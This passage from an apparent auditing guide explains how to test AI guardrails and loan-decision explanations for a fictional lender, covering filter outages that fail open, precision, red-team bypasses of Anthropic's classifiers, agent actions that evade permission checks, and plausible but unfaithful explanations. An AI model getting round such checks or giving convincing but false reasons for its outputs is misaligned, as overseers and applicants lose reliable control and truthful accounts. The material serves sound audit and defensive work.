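Other writers use "guardrail" more broadly. *ControlNET* (2025) counts training a model to follow human values as a guardrail. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) separates "intrinsic" guardrails, which shape what a model tends to do, from "external" ones, which limit what it can do. It places classifiers in the intrinsic group. When a provider tells the lender that its system "has guardrails", the auditor should ask which components the provider means.

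An instruction in the lender's system prompt, such as "Never mention the applicant's health", is not a guardrail. It works only through the model, which may fail to follow it, and nothing then checks the draft. It resembles a guardrail in that it has a version number, the lender can change it, and it probably reduces the number of bad drafts.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security organisation, advises against using a system prompt as a security control. It recommends using an independent system to inspect the output instead, and running critical checks, such as who may see which data, outside the model in a deterministic and auditable way.

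The auditor can still measure the instruction's effect by running the same applications with and without it. The lender could also give a second language model the prompt "Hold any draft that mentions health" and release only the drafts that this model passes. The second model is a guardrail even though it relies on a prompt, because it is separate from the model that writes the letters and its answer determines whether a draft goes out.

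### The main kinds and how they act

A classifier sorts text into categories, often with a score. An input classifier checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the model's reply. Microsoft's filter does both, rating text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, and the customer chooses the level at which it blocks. A blocked prompt produces an error instead of a reply. If the filter blocks a reply, it withholds the text and records the reason. But if an application shows replies piece by piece as the model writes them, the user may already have read the beginning of a reply when the filter blocks it. The lender avoids this problem because an officer must sign each letter before it is sent.

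Some text is harmful only as an answer to a particular question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced separate checks at Anthropic with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request. Their final version first applies a probe, which uses little computing power to check the signals inside the model as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier. Although the probe relies on the model's own signals, it is still a guardrail because a separate mechanism decides whether to stop the reply.

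Fixed rules look for exact features, such as the words on the lender's list of illnesses. They need little computing power and an auditor can read them, but they are poor at recognising meaning, so the list can miss "disability allowance". *Guardrails Between Agents* cites theoretical work suggesting that no filter that must recognise meaning can be complete, and limits its own checks to questions a computer can always answer. "Does the cited clause exist in the current policy?" is such a question, so a fixed rule suits it.

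Limits on tools and data restrict what the system can do, whatever text it produces. Red Hat, a software company, recommends lists of permitted tools, checks on the values passed to them, narrow access rights, and tools that verify authorisation themselves instead of relying on the model. The lender could give its system read-only access to one applicant's credit file and no power to send letters. If the system never receives medical records, it cannot copy a diagnosis from them. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats such limits as a complement to content filters. The lender needs both, because applicants may mention an illness on the form itself.

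A threshold can also send a case to a person. The lender might require a senior officer's approval for loans above €20,000, or for drafts with a filter score too high for automatic release but too low for automatic rejection. This is a guardrail only if the case waits for that approval. If the software releases a draft after 24 hours because nobody has opened it, the officer is notified but does not control the release. The auditor should find out what happens when the review queue is full.

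### Checking that the guardrail is in place

The auditor first compares the written description of the control with the configuration that is running. For the lender's filter, this means checking the version, the word list, the threshold, and whether the filter blocks text or only labels it. Watching someone export these settings is better than accepting a screenshot. Azure customers attach filter settings to particular deployments of a model, so the right settings may exist while the loan software runs on a deployment that uses different ones.

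The auditor also needs to know which safety settings applied on each day of the quarter. A version history would show this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* treats safety settings as versioned assets, with each change traceable to a person and a time.

Next, the auditor follows one application from the form to the letter, checking the retrieved policy passages, the model's draft, the filter's result, any review by a senior officer, the signature and the posted text. The text that the filter checked should match the text that the applicant received. If loan officers can edit a letter after it passes the filter, an officer could add a remark about an applicant's illness that the filter would never check. A walkthrough can reveal this design flaw even when the filter's log shows no errors.

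The auditor could test whether the filter responds by submitting fictitious applications, one that leads to a draft mentioning insulin and others that lead to harmless drafts. The harmless drafts are necessary because a filter that holds everything would pass a test made up only of bad drafts. The tests should run on the live system, or on a copy whose settings the auditor has compared with the live system's. The lender also needs to mark the test applications so that no fictitious decision enters its accounts.

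*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) uses a similar check before measuring the controls on AI agents, which are systems that act through other software. It attempts an action that the control must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses and records the refusal, because a control that has started running may not yet be enforcing anything. It also confirms each refusal by checking that the operating system shows no trace of the refused action. The lender's auditor can do the same by searching the outgoing post for drafts that the filter supposedly held.

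The auditor then lists everyone who can switch the filter off, weaken it or send drafts around it, including the provider's staff. Microsoft lets only approved customers turn its filters off completely, but others can still change the severity level at which the filters block content. The list should also include anyone who can roll back software, because an employee who cannot edit the filter may be able to restore an old release that did not include it. For each change during the quarter, the auditor should look for a reason and for approval by someone other than the person who made the change.

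Finally, the auditor matches every decision to a guardrail event, the record that the filter checked a particular draft. The auditor has to start from an independent list, such as the lender's loan accounts, because the filter's log omits drafts that never reached it. Toyoda and colleagues compare a control's records with events in the kernel, the core of the operating system. They classify each action as checked, bypassed (it took effect without a check) or prevented (something other than the control's policy blocked it).

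In one of the study's setups, with a permission check inside the agent and another on its outside connections, the controls checked all seven of the agent's requests to tools. Eight other actions, including writing files and opening direct network connections, took effect without any check. Even so, the controls' own logs would have looked complete. The experiments covered only four of the 15 routes the study identifies, and its conclusions about the rest come from analysis of the designs. An action counts as checked if it reached a control, whether or not the control judged it correctly.

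### The 120 decisions without an event

At the lender, 39,880 of the quarter's 40,000 decisions (99.7%) have a matching guardrail event. The percentage alone does not show whether anything went wrong with the other 120. The table gives the main possibilities.

| Possible cause | What the auditor would expect to see | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The filter was down or too slow | The decisions fall close together in time, with error messages | Unfiltered drafts went out |
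| Someone switched the filter off | The decisions fall between two configuration changes | Unfiltered drafts went out, perhaps without authority |
| The drafts took another route | The decisions share a branch, an officer or a loan product | The control does not cover all decisions |
| The filter ran but its record was lost | Other systems show that the drafts reached the filter | The filter may have worked, but the evidence is incomplete |
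| Reference numbers do not match | About 120 guardrail events have no decision | The matching is wrong, and possibly nothing else |
| There was no draft to check | The files show, for example, that the applicant withdrew | No fault, if the written control exempts such cases |

An outage of Microsoft's filter is easy to overlook. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, which engineers call "failing open". The reply carries the usual success code, and only an error message in a separate field shows that the filter did not run. An application that checks only the success code will treat the draft as having passed the filter. For the lender, it would be safer to hold the letter until the filter has run ("failing closed"), because an hour's delay is acceptable.

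The lender makes roughly 600 decisions per working day, so an outage of about an hour and a half would account for all 120 missing events. A nine-day outage would leave about 4,000 decisions without an event. If the filter was off for nine days and only 120 events are missing, it must have kept writing events after it stopped blocking drafts. The auditor should therefore check that each event exists and what result it records.

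The auditor can run all 120 letters through the correct version of the filter and have a person read them. If one draft in a thousand is bad and these 120 are typical, there is an 89% chance that none of them is bad. They may not be typical, especially if they came from the same branch or if someone chose to avoid the filter. Even if every letter is acceptable, the auditor should report that the filter failed to operate in those cases and that the failure did no harm.

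### Detection, false alarms and precision

An event proves that the filter processed a draft, not that its result was right. Three measures describe how well it works:

- The **detection rate** is the share of bad drafts that the filter holds.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of acceptable drafts that it holds.
- **Precision** is the share of held drafts that are actually bad.

Suppose 40 of the quarter's 40,000 requests produce drafts that mention the applicant's health or ethnicity. The filter catches 95% of these requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

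| | Filter holds the draft | Filter releases it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Acceptable drafts | about 400 | about 39,560 | 39,960 |
| Total | about 438 | about 39,562 | 40,000 |

The filter catches 38 bad drafts and misses two. It also raises about 400 false alarms, so only 38 of about 438 alarms, or 9%, are right. Precision is low because acceptable drafts outnumber bad ones by 999 to one, and even 1% of so many is far more than 38. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of drafts that are bad, then

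precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The same filter would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the drafts were bad. A provider could truthfully quote that figure and badly mislead the lender. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a filter that never held any drafts would classify 99.9% of them correctly, compared with 99% for this filter.

*StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for misbehaving AI agents, reports precision at a base rate of 8.1% bad cases. Its best detector caught 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, so about 60% of its alarms were right. A rule-based detector caught 86% but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only about 9% of its alarms were right. *StepShield* describes 8.1% as realistic, but the lender's rate is about eighty times lower, at one bad case in a thousand. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the best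 detector's alarms would be right.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. The lender's senior officers would review about seven alarms per working day, which may be a reasonable amount of work to stop 38 unlawful or hurtful letters. But an officer who releases more than nine in ten of the held drafts may start to release them all without reading them. The auditor should check how many of the 38 bad drafts the officers stopped, because a held draft still reaches the applicant if an officer releases it.

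Precision is easy to measure, because someone can read all 438 held drafts. The same reading gives the false-alarm rate, since nearly all drafts are acceptable. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the two missed drafts are among the 39,562 released ones. A random sample of 300 released drafts would have only about a 1.5% chance of including either of them. Even if the filter had missed all 40 bad drafts, a sample of that size would contain none of them about three times in four. If the sample contains no bad drafts, the sampling bound limits the number of misses to about 400, which doesn't help when there are only 40 bad drafts.

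The auditor therefore needs a set of drafts already known to be bad. If the filter holds back 95 out of 100, its detection rate for drafts of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The result applies to real drafts only if the test drafts resemble them. Bad drafts from earlier quarters are a good source, including some found through complaints, because a set containing only drafts the filter flagged would leave out the kinds it tends to miss.

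### What a bypass proves

A red-teamer is a tester who looks for any way to defeat a guardrail. One success proves that a bypass exists, even if it took a thousand attempts, but it doesn't show how often bad drafts get through in ordinary use. A random sample of ordinary cases can estimate that rate, but it reveals little about the risk from someone who searches for a weakness and then uses it repeatedly.

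An auditor should not divide one bypass by a thousand attempts and report a failure rate of 0.1%, because the attempts are not a random draw from the lender's applications and each one may build on the last. The sampling bound does not apply to them either. A report that testers found nothing is informative only if it also gives their skill, hours and access to the system.

In Anthropic's tests of one version of its classifiers, for example, participants in a paid testing programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a single method that obtained answers to all eight target questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert testers outside the programme did find such methods against the same classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort.

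The lender needs both kinds of evidence. Random samples and prepared drafts suit the filter that keeps an applicant's health out of letters, because nobody gains when a letter mentions it. But applicants gain from a favourable recommendation and may try to get around the guardrails that protect it, so those guardrails also need testers who try hard to defeat them.

### Published evaluations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution". On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

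Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared four later systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack obtained answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Added computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
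|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear. The ranking by resistance to attack is less certain because the counts are so small. Even if the attempts were independent, one discovery in 198,000 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, higher than the rate found for any other system. The best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats. The true miss rate may be higher, because the test counted an attack as caught if the probe raised a flag at any point in the reply.

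The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifier scored live traffic without affecting the replies. Nobody labelled the flagged exchanges as harmful or harmless, so the figure counts all alarms and is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. At the lender, a filter with 95% detection and a 0.05% false-alarm rate would raise only about 58 alarms a quarter, about two-thirds of them correct. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%, but the previous generation was already at 0.073% in their table, and the improvement over that is much smaller.

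The lender could not buy these classifiers separately, because Anthropic uses them around its own models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that a deployer could use, from 17 developers, including specialised filters and general-purpose models asked to judge whether text is harmful. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor. Their test of output filters contains 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of requests and replies, and they ran it five times. The table shows three of the five leading systems.

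| System | Type | Detection | False alarms | Delay per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.95 |

At these prices, GPT-5.2 would check the lender's 40,000 drafts for about $38 a quarter. The time senior officers spend on false alarms would cost far more, so the false-alarm rate should matter more to the lender's choice than the filter's price. A zero in the false-alarm column means no false alarms among 300 harmless pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 400 false alarms at the lender. Repeating the test on the same pairs does not lower that limit much. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline cases and tested no real deployment traffic.

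Results were worse for detecting attacks. Lakera Guard, a specialised product, detected the most, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of attacks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. These false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary loan applications, few of which look like attacks.

The first run of *BELLS-O* also showed that a filter can score higher on test cases written by a related model. A small Mistral model scored about 97% on the request test, part of which a related Mistral model had written. After a different model paraphrased those items, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The lender's auditor should therefore avoid testing a filter only on cases written by a model from the same family.

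*Safety-Flag* (2026), another benchmark, found much higher error rates for four specialised filters. The last three columns of the table apply these error rates to the lender's 40 bad and 39,960 acceptable drafts.

| Filter | Detection | False alarms | Bad drafts caught | False alarms per quarter | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.5% | 4.8% | 26 | about 1,920 | 1.3% |
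| WildGuard 7B | 89.1% | 13.1% | 36 | about 5,230 | 0.7% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 49.8% | 3.8% | 20 | about 1,520 | 1.3% |
| Aegis 7B | 83.3% | 18.7% | 33 | about 7,470 | 0.4% |

General-purpose models in *Safety-Flag* flagged 33% of harmless items on average, while the leading ones in *BELLS-O* flagged between 0% and 7%. The difference is probably partly because the *Safety-Flag* averages include weaker models and *BELLS-O* lacks borderline cases. Neither benchmark tests whether a filter catches mentions of an applicant's health or ethnicity in a loan letter. The lender can use the benchmarks to choose which filters to try, but an auditor should not use their figures as evidence about the filter the lender runs.

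### Why a passed test expires

Switching to a newer model can raise or lower a filter's error rates. In *BELLS-O*, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 on the attack tests (12.5% against 15.9%), but it also detected fewer attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). A lender that upgraded its filter from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 would get fewer complaints from staff but miss more attacks, and might notice only the drop in complaints.

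Whole classes of products can also change rank. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), the predecessor of *BELLS-O*, found that general-purpose models largely outperformed specialised filters. A year later, the best specialised filters matched the general-purpose models at judging harmful content.

Adding harmless text to the context can also change a guardrail's judgment. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the guardrails' judgment of the request in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% by model. Nearly three-quarters of these changes turned a correct judgment into a wrong one. Judgments of replies changed in 8.4% of cases. A single passage caused much of the effect.

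The lender's system also adds passages retrieved from its lending policy. If the filter receives them along with the draft, a new edition of the policy could change what the filter catches, even if the filter itself is unchanged. A test that gave the filter only the letters would not reveal this. Rewording the prompt can also change how the model phrases its drafts, so that a word list written for the old phrasing misses the new one.

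Guardrails may work less well when a system starts using a new language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that 20 guard models consistently did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. *SEA-Guard* (2026) measured how often Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, rated a harmful text as riskier than a harmless one. The filter scored 67% in English and 48% in Burmese, compared with 50% for guessing. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that filters trained partly on African-language data still performed better in English. Microsoft trained and tested its main text classifiers in eight languages and tells customers to do their own testing. Dutch and Polish are not among the eight, so a lender that uses these classifiers and starts sending letters in either language cannot rely on its earlier test results.

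The language of a guardrail's policy can also affect its scores. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a small test published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions about asylum in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three guardrails scored the answers against English and Farsi versions of the same policy. When only the policy's language changed, Glider's score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases. FlowJudge's did so in no more than 3.3%, but it gave high scores to almost everything, so its consistency may only reflect leniency.

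The asylum test also shows why a new use needs new test cases. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most travellers, but it could expose a political refugee to persecution, and a general safety filter would have no basis for blocking it. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guardrails against the rules of particular fields, including those of FINRA, which oversees US brokers. If the lender starts using its system for debt collection letters, a filter tested on loan refusals may miss threats or false claims about legal action, because nobody designed it to detect them.

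The table lists changes that should trigger a retest at the lender.

| Trigger | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the language model or the filter | All prepared cases, plus new drafts from the current model |
| A change to the prompt, the lending policy or the retrieved text | All prepared cases with the new text in place |
| A change to the word list, threshold, blocking mode or access rights | The live configuration, and cases on both sides of the threshold |
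| A new language, loan product or group of applicants | New cases written by people who know that language or use |
| A new tool, data source, sales channel or operating system | One case from start to finish, and the match between decisions and events |
| A bypass, a serious complaint or an unexplained missing event | Similar cases, including past decisions |
| An unexplained rise or fall in alarms | A sample of both held and released drafts |
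| No known change for three months | All prepared cases, in case the provider changed a hosted filter without notice |

An operating system can be a trigger because Toyoda and colleagues found that one control would load on only one of the kernel versions they tried. The lender can easily watch for unexplained changes in the number of alarms. With about 438 alarms a quarter, it should expect about 34 a week, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 20 or more than 50 in a week.

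The lender can run most of these tests automatically before each release. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated, reproducible audit procedures wherever feasible, but they also want protection against gaming. A provider that has every test case can adjust the filter until it passes them all, and the results will then be weak evidence of how the filter handles new drafts. The auditor should therefore keep some cases secret and replace them once the provider has seen them.

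## Explanations: what they must say and whether they are true

The lender's filter can hold back a letter that mentions an applicant's illness, but it will release a letter that gives a false reason in acceptable words. To find such letters, the auditor has to check both the form of each explanation and its truth. Form is easier to check because the auditor only has to read letters and files. To check truth, the auditor has to find out what drove the model's decision. Neither the applicant nor the lender can read that from the model, so the auditor has to run experiments on the system.

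### Kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least four kinds of statement, and any of them can be true while another is false.

| Kind | Example from the lender | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the outcome | "Your existing repayments take up 45% of your income." | Something else drove the refusal |
| Account of the process | "Our system compares each application with our lending policy, and a loan officer reviews the result." | The lender does not follow this process in practice |
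| Counterfactual | "With two fewer missed payments, we would have approved your loan." | The lender would still have refused |
| The AI's role in a human decision | "An AI system recommended refusal, and a loan officer decided." | The officer signed without considering the file |

The lender could send every refused applicant an accurate account of its process without telling any of them why it refused their loan. That would fall short of what the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A true counterfactual can also leave out the reason. If the lender refused someone because of missed payments, it might truthfully tell them, "If you had earned €10,000 a month, we would have approved your loan," without mentioning the missed payments.

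The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, divides explanations by subject. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations that use AI in decisions, lists six types:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for a decision, in accessible and non-technical language.
- **Responsibility:** who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a review by a person.
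- **Data:** which data went into a particular decision, and how.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to keep decisions unbiased, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the effects on the person and on society.

Each type of explanation has a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and governs the system, and an outcome-based part, about the particular decision. The reason in the lender's letter is an outcome-based rationale. The counterfactual serves one of the ICO's purposes for a rationale, helping people change their behaviour and get a better result next time, though it is not a separate type. If a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, the organisation must also explain how and why that person reached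 a judgement with the AI's help. Article 86 of the AI Act will require something similar.

An organisation does not need to give everyone all six types of explanation. The refused applicant mainly needs the rationale, the data and a contact for review. The auditor also needs the process-based parts, in more technical detail.

### Checks of form

Suppose the lender refused 12,000 of the quarter's 40,000 applications. The auditor first checks that each refusal has an explanation, starting from the loan accounts, as with guardrail events. A computer can check all 12,000 refusals for a matching letter and flag letters whose reason is blank or "other".

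The explanation must also be specific to the case. The auditor can group letters that use the same wording and read the largest groups. Many letters can properly give the same reason, since 3,000 applicants may really have repayments above 40% of their income. But "Your financial circumstances do not meet our requirements" is too general, because it would fit any refused applicant. If a letter contains figures, the auditor compares them with the file. If it doesn't, the auditor can remove the name and address, give the letter to a reader with five refused applications, and ask which one it belongs to. A reader who guesses would be right one time in five, so if readers do little better than that, the letters are too general.

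The last check of form is whether the reader could contest the decision. According to the ICO, knowing the reasoning lets a person judge whether it is flawed and argue coherently against it, and knowing the data lets them point out anything wrong, irrelevant or missing. The letter must therefore include the fact that counted against the applicant, its source and a way to request a review. The ICO also suggests saying how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider.

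The auditor can plant an error to test whether an explanation is specific enough to reveal mistakes. In a fictitious file, the credit agency still lists a €300 monthly loan that the applicant repaid a year ago. The auditor gives the refusal letter and the applicant's bank statements to someone who does not work in lending, and asks what is wrong. That person can find the mistake if the letter gives the reason as "Existing repayments of €900 a month, according to your credit report", but not if it gives only "Insufficient affordability".

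A letter can pass all these checks and still give a false reason for the decision, because every figure in it can match the file even if the lender decided by postcode.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation gives the actual reasons for a decision, while a plausible one convinces its reader. If a lender tells a loan applicant "Your repayments are too high", that is plausible for almost anyone with debts, whatever the real reason. A faithful explanation can sound absurd, for example if the model marked an applicant down because their employer's name resembled that of a bankrupt company. The lender has the strongest motive to replace the faithful explanation in such cases. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers also tends to reward reasons that read well, whether or not they are true.

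The auditor has to establish whose decision the letter explains. If the model recommended refusal because of high repayments, but the officer refused because the applicant's employer was about to close, a letter citing repayments accurately explains the model's recommendation but not the officer's decision. The officer's reason may go unrecorded unless the software prompts the officer to enter it.

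An explanation can also be more or less faithful. A recommendation may depend slightly on thirty facts and heavily on two, and a letter that listed all thirty would be hard to use. The lender could require the letter to name every factor that would, by itself, have changed the recommendation.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution methods divide a model's score among its features, the separate facts it takes as input. Many lenders use one based on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among cooperating players. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in a method called SHAP.

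Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's score when it knows only the features in the set *S*. The contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when the model learns feature *i* after already knowing *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature makes, over every order in which the features could arrive.

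Suppose a scoring model uses only income and missed payments. Its baseline score, without any information about the applicant, is 50. The score is 60 with the applicant's income alone, 30 with the missed payments alone, and 35 with both.

| Order | Scores | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | 50 → 60 → 35 | +10 | −25 |
| Missed payments, then income | 50 → 30 → 35 | +5 | −20 |
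| Average | | **+7.5** | **−22.5** |

The contributions add up to −15, the difference between the applicant's 35 and the baseline of 50. Income helped this applicant, so a refusal letter that gave low income as the reason would contradict the attribution.

That conclusion depends on the baseline. A model cannot really run with a feature missing, so the software substitutes a value from a comparison applicant or group. The baseline of 50 might be the score of an average applicant. If the analyst instead uses a typical approved applicant, who earns more and has missed fewer payments, the numbers might be as follows.

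| | Average applicant as baseline | Approved applicant as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 50 | 70 |
| With this applicant's income only | 60 | 62 |
| With this applicant's missed payments only | 30 | 45 |
| With both | 35 | 35 |
| Contribution of income | +7.5 | −9 |
| Contribution of missed payments | −22.5 | −26 |

The applicant, the model and the final score are the same, but income now counts against the applicant. Both calculations are correct. The left column compares the applicant with everyone who applies, and the right column compares them with people who got a loan. The lender could choose the baseline that gives the more convenient reasons, so the auditor should check that the lender chose one baseline before calculating any results and used it for every letter.

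The explanation also depends on how the software fills the gaps. If it draws the missing value from similar applicants, a fact that the model never uses can receive part of the credit because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

A Shapley value also differs from a counterfactual. Missed payments contributed −22.5 to the score, but replacing them with the average applicant's record would raise it by 25, from 35 to 60. Whether a score of 60 is enough depends on the pass mark, which is not in the formula.

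The method is harder to apply to the lender's language model, which produces a recommendation instead of a score. The auditor could use the percentage of repeated runs that end in approval as the score. But 24 features give about 16.8 million combinations, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. Deleting the income from an application form also leaves a form unlike those the model normally receives, and the gap itself may affect the recommendation.

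### Why an outsider cannot verify one explanation

An applicant receives the result of such a method, or a sentence based on it, but cannot see the calculation. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this with being turned away from a club. A bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour will not admit it and will point to something like their shoes instead. The same argument applies to the lender.

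1. An explanation is informative only if it holds as a rule. "We refused you because your repayments exceed 40% of your income" implies that the lender refuses other applicants above 40% too.
2. An applicant who has one decision and one explanation can check that the stated reason is true of their own case and fits the decision. They cannot check whether the rule holds for anyone else.
3. For any single decision, there is a rule that uses only permitted facts and gives the same result for this applicant.
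4. A dishonest lender can therefore decide by postcode, construct such a rule afterwards and explain the rule instead.
5. An honest lender that really used the rule would send exactly the same explanation.

It follows that one explanation cannot show an outsider which kind of lender sent it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to prove. In the extreme case, the rule is to refuse anyone with this applicant's exact combination of facts and approve everyone else. That would be a strange explanation, but half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted facts refuse this applicant, so the lender has plenty of better ones to choose from. Le Merrer and Trédan also give a practical method for decision trees, which are models that reach a result through a series of questions. Their algorithm removes each question about a forbidden fact and reconnects the tree along the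 branch that this person took. The resulting tree is shorter, gives this person the same decision and contains nothing forbidden.

The two researchers chose the strict standard in premise 1 to make lying as hard as possible. A critic could reject the premise, since few lenders would treat their stated reasons as strict rules. But rejecting it would leave the applicant worse off, because a looser explanation is easier to fake.

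The argument doesn't imply that lenders lie, since an honest lender whose system generates unfaithful reasons will send letters that look just as good. An applicant can sometimes refute an explanation even though they can't verify it. If the letter gives repayments of 45% and the applicant's bank statements show 20%, the stated reason is false.

### Comparing many cases

One way to check explanations is to collect many decisions and look for contradictions. If a bouncer says he turned you away for wearing white shoes and then admits someone else in white shoes, he did not give you the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan define an "incoherent pair" as two cases with the same permitted facts but different decisions. They prove that a model has such a pair if and only if it uses a forbidden fact. Finding one pair therefore proves that the model uses a forbidden fact, but ruling this out requires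 a search of every possible input.

To see how rare these pairs are, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset, which has 24 features for each of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden. They then took 50 customers who were not in the training data and gave each one the forbidden facts of each of the others in turn. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when all four facts were replaced together, and in 0.27% when only sex and marital status were replaced.

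By the same formula as for a clean sample, a tester would need about 106 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction when changing all four facts, and about 1,700 when changing only sex and marital status. The paper gives 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. An auditor who can submit test applications could manage either amount. This is unrealistic for an applicant, and a provider can also limit or block people who send many requests.

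The proof assumes a model that always gives the same result for the same input. The lender's language model can give different recommendations for the same application, so one incoherent pair is not proof, and the auditor needs to run each application repeatedly.

The auditor may have no way to submit test applications, and may have to rely on real decisions and their explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule *g* that is supposed to match the model *f* within a region *R* around the applicant. For example, the rule might be "refuse" for everyone with a similar income and similar repayments. The local loss is the probability that the rule and the model disagree about a randomly chosen case in the region:

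*L* = Pr[ *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ is in *R* ]

The auditor chooses how much disagreement to tolerate and tries to estimate the share of explanations that exceed that limit. This requires several real cases inside the regions the explanations cover. If λ is the share of the population in the smallest region, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ, so halving that share roughly doubles the number of cases.

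In the lender's case, suppose a region contains only applicants in the same tenth as the refused person on each relevant fact, and that the facts are independent. With three facts, the region covers one applicant in a thousand, or about 40 of the quarter's 40,000. With six, it covers one in a million, and the lender would probably wait about 25 quarters for another case in the region.

An explanation may have to apply to a very small region of cases to be accurate. In an artificial example with *d* features, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that any explanation of a common type must either disagree with the model on at least a sixth of the region it covers or cover no more than 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 24 features, that limit is about one case in 94 billion. They conclude that in complex settings neither applicants nor the organisations that represent them can verify explanations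 by pooling the applicants' letters.

The result has three limits that matter for the lender. Explanations can still be auditable when the data has few columns, as in some credit decisions. The proof does not cover Shapley values, because they do not specify a region or a rule within it. It also assumes that cases arrive at random, but an auditor who can submit invented applications can place them all inside the region. Even a successful check of this kind is not enough, because rules that closely match the model can still mislead in other ways.

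The other reply to the verification argument is to give auditors access to the model, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider the only way forward. An auditor with access can confirm which version made a decision, run it on chosen inputs and calculate the attributions independently. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest developing cryptographic methods that would let a provider prove that an explanation came from the model that made the decision, without revealing the model. For a small scoring model, access may be enough to check whether an explanation is true, but reading a language model's billions of parameters does not reveal why it recommended refusal.

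### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. The lender's provider might offer this text as the explanation for each recommendation. It looks like better evidence than the letter because it is more detailed and comes before the recommendation.

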